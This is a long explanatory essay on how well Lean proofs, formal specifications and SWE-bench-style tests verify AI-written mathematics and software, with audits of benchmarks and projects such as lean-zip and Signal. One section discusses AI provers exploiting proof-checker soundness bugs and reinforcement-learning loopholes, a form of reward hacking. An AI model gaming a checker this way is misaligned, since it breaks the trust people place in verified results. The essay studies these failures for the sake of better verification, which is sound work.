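The best-known evidence on compiler bugs comes from Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. Yang, Chen and colleagues described it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They built it to produce only programs that have a single meaning under the rules of C, then compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If two compiled versions gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently turned others into code that gave wrong answers.

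One of those compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program should. The few errors that Csmith found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover, such as an unverified early stage of translation and an incomplete description of the processor's instructions. By early 2011 the researchers had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find wrong-code errors.

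A compiler can also be sabotaged. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the Turing Award lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, describes how he did it. He first altered a compiler to add a back door whenever it compiled the Unix login program, so that the program would accept a password of his choosing. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration, which detected when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both changes into the new copy. He could then delete both changes from the source, and any compiler built from that source with the altered compiler would still add the back door. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself.

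Few people can follow that advice, but using two unrelated compilers makes such a fault much less likely to go unnoticed. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Because Lean's compiler builds con-leche and the Rust compiler builds con-ron, an accidental bug is very unlikely to affect both in the same way, and a saboteur would have to corrupt both. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has had a single command that rechecks a project with the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. De Moura warns that this does not yet scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

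When a compiler introduces a mistake into ordinary software, a test suite may reveal it because the tests run the compiled program. A proof about the source code doesn't rule out such a mistake unless the compiler is verified too.

### Whether models look for these bugs

Brossard's advisory quotes de Moura as saying, in reaction to the July bug, that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and that such incidents would keep happening. Breitner, writing in December, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky.

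The two statements are compatible, because de Moura's is about what models can do and Breitner's is about what they tend to do. The capability is well established, since models helped to find at least three of the problems described above. There is less evidence about the tendency, because Breitner can speak only for what he has seen, and a successful exploit might go unnoticed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for each accepted proof, will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Their three DeepSeek proofs show that a model can benefit from a bug without being asked to, but not that it searched for one. Training could still make such proofs more common, because a proof that exploits a loophole receives the same reward as a real one.

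### Checker bugs compared with wrong statements

So far, wrong statements have done much more damage than broken checkers. Every kernel bug in de Moura's postmortem can be reached only with a metaprogram, which someone writing an honest proof has no reason to build. A formal statement can be wrong just because someone was careless or nobody has finished the work. According to Xena, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 results that OpenAI released in October, or 13%, does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the conjecture would be mistaken, even though every checker had worked properly.

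Checker bugs are also easier to repair than wrong statements. One fix protects every user who installs it, and users can recheck old proofs overnight. Someone who understands both the mathematics and the Lean code has to find each wrong statement, and finding one does little to help correct the others.

Bugs in a proof checker's kernel could become a greater risk if models began to search for them routinely, so an unreviewed proof from a model should be checked with current versions of at least two unrelated checkers. Once that is done, the formal statement is probably a more likely source of error than the checkers. Adding more checkers won't catch a mistake in the statement, because they all check the proof against that same statement.

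## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal claim it stands for. Lean cannot check this, because the informal claim is an English sentence or an idea in someone's head.

Buzzard gives a two-line example on Xena that compiles and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Fermat meant positive numbers, and Lean's natural numbers include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Nobody could prove it in Lean, so anyone who tried would probably find the mistake eventually.

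Other mistakes leave a statement provable. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) compares three Lean versions of the extreme value theorem, stated as "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, are an example of a compact set.

| Version | Formal statement, in words | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| A | In any non-empty compact set, there is a point where the function is at least as high as at every other point | Yes, and it is the theorem |
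| B | The same, for any compact set | No, because the empty set has no points |
| C | In any non-empty compact set, for each point there is a point where the function is at least as high | Yes, but trivially, because the two points can be the same |

Lean's type check accepts all three. A prover will fail on B, but it can prove both A and C, and the verdict doesn't show which is a real theorem and which is trivial. B is the most literal translation, since the English sentence does not require the set to be non-empty. Mathematicians take it for granted that the set is non-empty, so a faithful translation has to include conditions that they leave out.

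A formal statement that is stronger than intended is often false, which wastes the prover's time but doesn't mislead anyone. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous because it can lead to a false accept. The extreme case is a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other, which is true whatever it concludes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The theorem was meant to define a sequence's smallest period by requiring that no smaller number be a period. The smaller numbers included zero, and every sequence repeats after a shift of zero, so no sequence could satisfy the condition.

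People can miss such mistakes until a prover exploits them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the formal version of Problem 124 in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had noticed until then that the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős intended.

### An audit of five benchmarks

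Researchers measure provers on collections of formal statements, so unfaithful statements distort the scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used collections: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Other researchers have corrected, ported and split some of these, so the audit covered 13 versions with about 10,000 problems, many of them counted several times. Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings.

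Findings are warnings, and many are harmless. Most come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 when both are natural numbers. A translator who forgets this can change a problem's meaning without causing an error in Lean. The checkers therefore flag every division whose divisor they cannot prove to be non-zero, and these flags make up nearly a third of the findings. Often something else in the problem rules out zero. When the researchers had a language model review such warnings for ProverBench, its dismissals cut that benchmark's findings by 35% without removing any confirmed error.

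Only 398 findings came with a certificate that a machine can check, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its assumptions contradict each other. About half of these appear to concern ProverBench files that declare an axiom or leave a proof unfinished. That is a defect, because a prover could cite the axiom, but it does not mean that the problem misstates the mathematics. Another 79 are counterexamples.

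A defect rate calculated by dividing 398 by the number of problems, about 4%, would mean little. It would count some faults once for each version of a benchmark, and it would omit every statement that is provable but means the wrong thing, because the checkers never compare the Lean with the English.

The defects can lower or raise scores. The researchers took 20 problems with certified faults, all unprovable as written, and corrected them by hand. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. In ProofNet, the main fault was instead that some statements were too weak, and the provers' pass rates fell on a version that people had corrected. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and if their effects cancel, the score will look reasonable. Twenty problems are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but they show that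 a failure on one of these benchmarks may be no evidence about the prover's ability.

Sometimes the English statement is wrong too, and then even a faithful translation of it is false. One ProverBench problem gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The pair x = 1, y = 4 solves the equation and makes u equal to 2, so x + u√3 is 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The formula has x and u swapped.

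The auditors appear to have misjudged one case, which shows how hard the work is. They object that the Lean version of a linear algebra exercise omits a condition they call essential, that the vector space has finite dimension. The exercise asks for a proof that some subspace meets the null space of a linear map only at zero and has an image under the map equal to the map's full range. Such a subspace also exists in infinite dimensions, by the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean version is therefore true and more general, so a proof of it would also prove the exercise.

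### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a result, especially if a model wrote the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a page on a website that AI agents write, quotes all four:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

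Programs can answer most of the last three questions. Compiling a large project may take a powerful computer, and Buzzard does it in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. Comparator and the independent kernels deal with the third and fourth questions. Answering the first requires a reader who knows both Lean and the mathematics.

For roughly 38 of OpenAI's 290 results, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, so these results fail on the first question. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the Lean code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis also does not state the main theorem. Buzzard has no reason to expect failures among the results that nobody has fully checked yet.

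Checking that a formal statement says what was meant can take a lot of reading. In Buzzard's Fermat example, the reader has to check two lines. A harder case is the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists several infinite families of these groups and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions the statement depends on. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions of them carefully.

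He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The reasoning is good, but it covers only some mistakes. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. But if a definition is so broad that the list includes groups that don't belong, or if the definition of "simple" is too narrow, the theorem only becomes easier to prove. A proof therefore makes omissions very unlikely but leaves those other mistakes for a human reader to find.

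An open problem has no known proof to test its formalization against. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. If a model proved that statement, people would have to read those lines to know what it had proved.

This still takes far less reading than checking a whole proof. *Why Lean?* (2026), a set of personal notes, cites an estimate that 95% to 99% of a typical Lean project needs no human review if readers trust Lean and Mathlib. The rest consists of definitions and statements, where mistakes are common. Artificial Wasteland's agents put Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind their own website. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files proved, and the agents listed twenty further discrepancies to deal with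 later. The sample is small, and the agents were checking work by other instances of a model, so they may have missed some discrepancies.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support formalising all of mathematics but warn that doing it badly would more likely cause lasting damage than merely waste resources. For example, later proofs could build on an unfaithful definition, and correcting it would then break all of them.

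### Testing for faithfulness

A program can't compare a Lean statement with an idea, so the available tests compare it with something else. Mohammad and Sheikh use logical consequences. A language model reads the English claim and writes probes, some of which should follow from the claim and some of which should not. Another model translates the probes into Lean. A prover then has 30 seconds per probe to work out whether the probe follows from the formal statement, or the formal statement from the probe. For the extreme value theorem, one probe might be that every continuous function on the numbers from 0 to 1 has a maximum. This follows immediately from version A but not from version C. Testing in both directions matters because a statement that is too strong implies everything the right one does.

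The method was tested on more than 2,100 pairs of English and Lean statements, many with errors introduced by fixed rules. It caught 89.6% of the faulty statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the good ones. At the same false-alarm rate, asking a leading language model to judge each pair caught 63.3%, and checking whether the Lean statement was provable caught 41.2%.

These rates leave a fair number of errors behind. In a separate test on real output, a leading translation model translated 19.4% of statements unfaithfully. If the method performed equally well there, then out of 1,000 translated statements it would catch about 174 of the 194 unfaithful ones and pass about 802 statements, of which 20, or 2.5%, would be unfaithful. That is probably good enough for a training set, but it would be a poor guarantee for a library with 200,000 theorems.

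The method is also flawed in principle. Mohammad and Sheikh count a formal statement as faithful if Lean can prove it equivalent to nearly all the versions that competent mathematicians would accept. But any two provable statements are provably equivalent, because a theorem follows from any premise, even an irrelevant one. Versions A and C are both theorems, so each implies the other, and the triviality counts as faithful. In practice the method can tell them apart only because its prover is weak and finds just short derivations. Mohammad and Sheikh trace 63% of their false alarms on real output to proofs that the prover failed to finish, and suggest using a stronger one. That would reduce the false alarms, but a strong enough prover could prove any two theorems equivalent, so the method could no longer tell them apart.

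One of Mohammad and Sheikh's case studies contains an error that they don't mention. The English claim was that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. In other words, if a map between groups respects their operations and sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two elements to the same place. The Lean version replaced the group with a monoid, a similar structure whose operation can't always be undone. This version passed their test for faithfulness, and they treat the change as a harmless difference of convention that no probe could detect. But the claim is false for monoids. For example, take the whole numbers from zero up, under addition, and map zero to 0 and every other number to 1, where combining two results means taking the larger. This map respects both operations and sends only zero to the identity, but it sends both 5 and 6 to 1.

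Language models are useful as a first screen. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave models 92 pairs of English and Lean statements, with known errors of six kinds, and asked about each kind in turn. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so a reviewer who followed up every alarm would spend most of the time on statements without the suspected error.

The most demanding test of a definition is to prove things with it. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate nearly all of a logic textbook into Lean. One of the book's rules allows a proof to go from "x has this property" to "everything has this property", provided that x is arbitrary. The book gives that condition at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Without it, someone who had assumed that x is even could conclude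 that every number is even. Lean accepted the definition because it is legitimate to define and study an unsound rule of inference.

Nobody noticed the error until the agents repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem about the rules. They couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong, and a human expert had to trace the problem to its source. In other cases, agents that inherited a false statement worked around it instead of correcting it, and the faults spread through everything built on it. The experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

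The researchers then turned the corrected version into a benchmark, on which the best of 17 models successfully translated 20.3% of the textbook's items. That figure is probably somewhat too low, because the automatic checker could reject a faithful translation that it failed to recognise as equivalent to the reference version, even though the task fixed the names and general form of each answer.

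When a model translates a proof as well as a statement, the formal proof may also differ from the written one. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, made 2,637 small edits to written theorems and proofs, many of which introduced errors. For example, a proof that correctly went from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14 might be changed to give 2x = 16. A faithful translator would copy the mistake into Lean, where the kernel would reject it. The seven models they tested mostly failed to follow edits to the proofs, and often restored the original step. This helps someone who only wants a valid proof of the theorem, but someone checking the written proof may get a valid Lean version of a different argument and conclude that a flawed paper is sound.

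### lean-zip

For programs, the formal statement is a specification, and the commonest way to get it wrong is to prove something true and useful that is less than the user wanted. A good example is lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, had Claude write it with minimal human guidance, as *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* describes. Claude first wrote a readable implementation, which passed zlib's existing test suite, and then proved theorems about it. The main one is:

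*for every sequence of data shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes, and every compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original data.*

The theorem covers only files up to about one gigabyte. This limit comes from the way Claude constructed the proof, not from the compression format, and a human engineer would probably remove it.

This is a round-trip theorem, and it rules out data loss, the worst failure of a compression program. No finite set of tests could establish it. But the theorem also holds for a "compress" and a "decompress" that both return their input unchanged, and so compress nothing. *Lean 4 Codec Proofs*, a page of programming notes, proves the round trip for this pair.

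The theorem leaves out two things that users want. One is that other programs can read the output. A pair of functions could satisfy the theorem using a private format that no other software understands. Porto and de Melo's *Foundations for Formally Verified Network Protocol Parsers in Lean 4* proves that a network protocol parser recovers whatever the matching serialiser writes, and also that the parser accepts only what the serialiser would have written. Adding the second theorem would not help here, because functions that return their input unchanged satisfy both.

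A separate formal description of the format would help. Senjak (2018) wrote one for DEFLATE, the method at the core of zlib, because he found the official standard hard to read and confusing in places. He cautions that his description can't be verified, only compared with an English document, which is the same problem mathematicians have with their definitions. In lean-zip, the old test suite supplies some evidence that the code follows the format, since a pair of functions that change nothing could not read a file that the original zlib had compressed.

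The formal statement also doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input. No theorem could guarantee this for every input, because there are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. Any program that shrinks them all must send at least two of them to the same output and lose data. Users want ordinary files to become smaller, but nobody has a formal definition of an ordinary file, so compressing a few hundred of them and measuring the results is a better check than any proof.

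*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a later search for faults that the theorems had missed. Claude worked on a copy of lean-zip with the theorems and documentation removed, so that it would not learn that the code was verified and give up. It spent about 19 hours fuzzing the program, which means running it on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to see whether it crashes. After 105,823,818 runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code, but two bugs elsewhere.

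The first bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. A ZIP file's header gives the size of the data inside, and the parser used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program checks the stated size against the size of the file.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. It held this sum in 64 bits, so the count wrapped around to zero at 2⁶⁴. A request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore reserved only 23, and the program could write far more than 23 bytes there. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time. Because the runtime is part of the trusted base, a theorem about lean-zip's source code could not have ruled the bug out.

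The post reasonably concludes that verification works where people apply it, but the clean result for the verified code is weaker evidence for the theorems than it looks. The round-trip theorem concerns wrong output, whereas the fuzzers were mainly looking for crashes and memory errors, which Lean largely prevents in any program, verified or not. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, credited Lean's type system. The unverified archive parser supports this explanation, because although it crashed, its own code did not corrupt memory either.

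De Moura argues that a proof cannot be gamed because it covers all inputs. That is true of the property stated in the theorem, but a model could still satisfy lean-zip's main theorem with two functions that do nothing, just as the empty list satisfied a weak specification of sorting. De Moura suggests a good remedy, which is to use a slow, simple program as the specification for a fast one. People can read and run the simple program, and it defines the correct output for every input, so a do-nothing version could not be equivalent to it. It doesn't specify properties such as speed, however, and someone still has to write it correctly.

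### Specifications for real software

Until recently, proofs took so much work that few projects got far enough for the specification to be the main worry. The best-known one that did is seL4, the operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) cites a retrospective which found that seL4's engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on design and implementation. Langley expects language models to remove most of that work. He argues that once the statement is right, it hardly matters what the proof looks like as long as it exists.

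According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the seL4 engineers also had to revise their specifications repeatedly to match the behaviour they intended. The engineers publish a list of the proof's assumptions, including that the hardware and the kernel's hand-written assembly code work correctly. The list is valuable because users can see from it where to look for faults that the proof can't exclude.

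*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes how the company Runtime Verification tried dividing the work between people and models. It translated cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean and used AI provers on the resulting theorems. The provers handled routine steps well, but people still designed the specifications, chose the mathematical abstractions, and proved the harder theorems largely by hand.

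Two theorems that an AI prover called Aleph completed in February 2026 show how much depends on the specification. Both concern a function that decides how many times to halve a problem in one round of a cryptographic check. The first is that the function's answer never exceeds a fixed maximum. The second is that the answer never exceeds the number of halvings left before the problem reaches its final size, and this theorem covers only the case in which no further input is waiting to join. Klaus and colleagues correctly describe both limits as necessary for the soundness of later rounds, but a function that always returned zero would satisfy both theorems, and the check would never progress.

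The largest recent project is Google DeepMind's proof about Signal, the encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean to prove that the compiled code of Signal's core library has certain security properties. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as over three million. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and other agents then worked on the proofs alone. Lean's kernel checked each proof against the approved specification.

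The result depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor's instructions. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is still a lot to check, and a mistake in it could make the theorems mean less than they seem to. Even if those lines are correct, the theorems do not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation, or side-channel attacks such as those based on timing, according to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. Someone who read only that AI had verified Signal might well assume that the proof covered these too.

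A proof may also concern a model of a program instead of the program itself. Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, calls this a common issue with verification tools. A team can prove a design correct in one language and then implement it wrongly in another. DeepMind avoided most of this problem by working from the compiled code. The alternative is to test whether the model and the program behave alike.

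*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) checks a formal model against real software on a large scale. CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code, and Python has no precise written definition to check it against. AI agents translated CPython's functions into Lean line by line and compared each translation with the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent had to approve each function, and 4,071 have passed so far, about 16% of CPython. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

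Many of those bugs lay in odd cases that the manual hardly mentions, such as an object that changes a dictionary while the dictionary is searching for it. To prove anything about a function, the agents had to settle what it does in every such case, so they had to examine cases that ordinary users and testers rarely do. But the evidence that the Lean copies match the real program still comes from tests, so a copy could differ from the original on an input that nobody tried, and the proofs would then cover only the copy.

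## How much of a program's behaviour a test suite covers

Most software has no proof of correctness, so people usually judge an AI-written program by running tests on it. The most closely studied tests are those in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. Thousands of AI-written patches have passed or failed these tests, and researchers have since checked how many of the results were wrong.

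### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each SWE-bench task comes from a repair a developer already made, known as the reference patch. The original version, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the text of an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the project's code from before the repair. It writes a patch without seeing the tests. The benchmark then runs the tests that came with the reference patch and a set of regression tests.

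Two later versions work the same way. For SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks for vague issues and unfair tests, and kept 500. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. These tasks usually need larger changes, and each comes with a list of requirements as well as the issue.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instructions passes the tests and every other solution fails. Tests from a real repair often don't meet this standard, because the developer wrote them to confirm one particular fix. They can miss mistakes the developer didn't make and depend on details that another correct fix would handle differently.

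### Wrong patches that pass

One task in DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, was to let users of a programming language assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. Assigning the list 1, 2, 3 to itself in reverse should give 3, 2, 1. One model's patch copied the items one at a time, so it overwrote the last item before reading it and produced 1, 2, 1. The patch passed because the tests only assigned values from a separate list. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, found the bug by writing a test for the missing case.

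Estimates of how common such patches are depend heavily on how hard researchers look. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write extra tests, and found that the original tests were insufficient for 26 tasks in Verified and 23 in Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench; 13 tasks were in both groups. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 15.7% of the patches that had passed in Verified (92 of 584) and 28.4% in Lite (170 of 599). These percentages cover only the tasks where the method found the tests insufficient, not the whole benchmark. The researchers also found that the program that reads the test results misread the names of tests whose log entries ran over two lines. Correcting this exposed more wrong patches, including 79 in Verified.

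SWE-bench's grading can also miss faulty patches because it runs only the test files that the developer changed during the repair. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's tests on patches from three AI agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and 7.8% of the patches failed. They also found inputs on which 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference patch. A difference is not necessarily a mistake, and when they inspected 77 of these patches by hand, they were certain that only 28.6% were wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong.

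In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed Verified's tests, taken from the 30 leading agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%), while UTBoost's extra tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041. With the stronger tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Some of the rejected patches were clearly wrong. One task concerned Django, a framework for building websites, whose administration pages have a button for saving a copy of a record. Django showed the button to users with permission to change records, but it should have required permission to add them, because saving a copy creates a new record. One agent's patch required both permissions. The original tests did not include a user who could add records but not change them, so they did not detect that the patch still wrongly hid the button from such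 users.

Other rejections are more doubtful, because a new test can be unfair too. Yu and colleagues inspected the stronger tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 had tests that depended on details of the reference patch. They corrected these tests before reporting the 2,184 rejections. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions that 53 out of 500 is a share of tasks, so it should not be read as the share of good patches that the tests reject. Even the opening example in *SWE-ABS* is disputable. The stronger tests rejected 25 patches for not converting a database password to text when it was stored as a number. As the researchers summarise the issue, the only change requested was to how the password is passed on.

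Yao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. Their system has an AI agent list the requirements in the task description and write tests for any that a patch may have missed. It keeps a test only if the reference patch passes it, and a second agent discards tests for behaviour the description doesn't require. Of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one of the remaining tests. The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 2,848 of the attempts and had a failure rate of 43.5%. The rate was 29.2% on Pro and 7.6% on Verified.

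The 7.6% covers 805 attempts by a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't contradict the 19.8% for an older set of agents. But part of the gap probably comes from the stricter standard for calling a patch wrong. When Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on three of their benchmarks, their own audit confirmed only about half of its rejections. The high rate on DeepSWE is more surprising, because its tests were written by hand specifically to avoid weak ones. Its tasks are long, which may leave more requirements to overlook.

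### Correct patches that fail

One task in SWE-bench Verified asks for a diagram tool to display Python's type hints. The developer's fix added a helper function named "get_annotation", which the tests import by name. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a patch that displays the hints correctly but names its helper something else fails before the tests can check anything. In another task, the issue reports that a function for solving equations misses the root zero. The developer fixed two other faults at the same time, and the tests check all three, so a model that repairs only the reported fault fails.

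Both examples come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks from the benchmark and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of one implementation, as in the first example, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the issue did not describe, as in the second.

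The 138 tasks were ones that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests can make a model keep failing, so flawed tasks were bound to be overrepresented. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the 59.4% rate therefore can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But the audit found 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

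OpenAI recommended that developers switch to Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing all 731 of Pro's public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review led by AI agents judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a review by human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI summarises this as about 30%. The broken tasks include those whose tests are too weak, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, so the 30% figure is not a false-reject rate.

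A model can pass some broken tasks. The lower of the two estimates is that 200 tasks are broken, which would leave 531 sound ones. The best pass rate that OpenAI reports on Pro is 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so by that estimate the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of these passes. A model can also guess an unstated detail, or remember it because the repair was in its training data.

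Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked only for tests that are too strict. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, but not the reference patch, and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. They counted a task as flawed only if both models flagged it. The method flagged 89% of tasks whose tests people had already identified as too strict, and 4% of tasks known to be fine. It flagged 23% of Verified (117 of 500 tasks) and 35% of Pro (258 of 731).

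One flagged task concerns a date-picking form that crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The tests require the form to return exactly "0-0-0" in that case, a requirement missing from the issue. A natural fix is to return the date as the user typed it, as the form already does with other invalid dates, but that patch fails the tests even though it stops the crash.

A model assigned the flags and could be wrong, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran an experiment. From the flagged tasks, they collected 2,186 patches that had passed the regression tests but failed the tests for the reported fault. They then had a model loosen only the test requirements that the issue left open, and 61% of the patches passed. Loosening a test will let more patches pass even if the original was fair, so they also forced the model to loosen unflagged tests, and 29% of patches passed those. The difference is good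 evidence that many flagged tests are unfair, but it doesn't show that 61% of the patches were correct. One of the loosened tests would accept a file path that the issue gives no reason to accept.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of another collection of repair tasks, requires stronger evidence that tests are unfair. An AI agent must write a patch that follows the task description but differs from the reference patch in the disputed detail, and the tests count as unfair only if they reject that patch. Anyone who doubts the verdict can then examine the patch.

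Fixing unfair tasks can raise scores a great deal. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of Pro's 731 tasks and discarded 89. In 119 of the repairs, they added to the instructions a requirement that the tests already enforced. They kept such a repair only if a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference patch, wrote a passing solution from the new instructions alone. In one task, the tests expected a program to list an application as "Sample", but the instructions had led models to write "Sample.app". Once the instructions mentioned the shorter form, all five systems in the comparison solved the task, which no system had solved before. Most of the other repairs were to the grading setup. Some graders, for example, ran a project's entire test suite and could run out of memory, which caused good patches to fail.

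The best system now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so faults in the benchmark caused nearly all of the failures that had seemed to show the limit of the models' ability.

### Correcting a score for both kinds of error

If the error rates are known, a little algebra recovers the true score. Let a be the false-accept rate, the share of wrong patches that pass, and b the false-reject rate, the share of correct patches that fail. (In the earlier formula for proofs, a had a different meaning.) If a model truly solves a share t of the tasks, its observed score consists of the correct patches that pass, t(1 − b), plus the wrong ones that pass, (1 − t)a. Solving for t gives:

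*true rate = (observed score − a) / (1 − a − b)*

| Observed score | True rate if a = 0.5 and b = 0.05 | True rate if a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 50% |
| 80% | 67% | 83% |
| 90% | 89% | 100% |

An observed 80% can therefore be too high or too low. The two errors cancel exactly when the observed score equals a / (a + b), which is 91% for the first pair of rates and 75% for the second. Lower scores overstate the true rate, and higher scores understate it. The correction also enlarges differences between scores, along with any error in the observed score. In the middle column, each point of observed score corresponds to about 2.2 points of true rate.

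The audits' figures need a rough conversion before they can be used in the formula, because SWE-ABS's 19.8% is the share of passing patches that are wrong, whereas a is the share of wrong patches that pass. The 30 leading agents passed about 74% of Verified on average. SWE-ABS's tests lowered that by 14.6 points, and Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise the typical leading agent's score by at most 9, which leaves a true rate of about 68%. Wrong patches that passed would then make up 14.6 of the 32 points that the agents did not truly solve, so a is about 0.46. Correct patches that failed would make up 9 of the 68 points that they did solve, so b is about 0.13. Both estimates are probably too high, since the 9 points are an upper bound and some of SWE-ABS's rejections are doubtful. Still, they show that an a of 0.3 or more is realistic even for a benchmark that 93 developers had screened.

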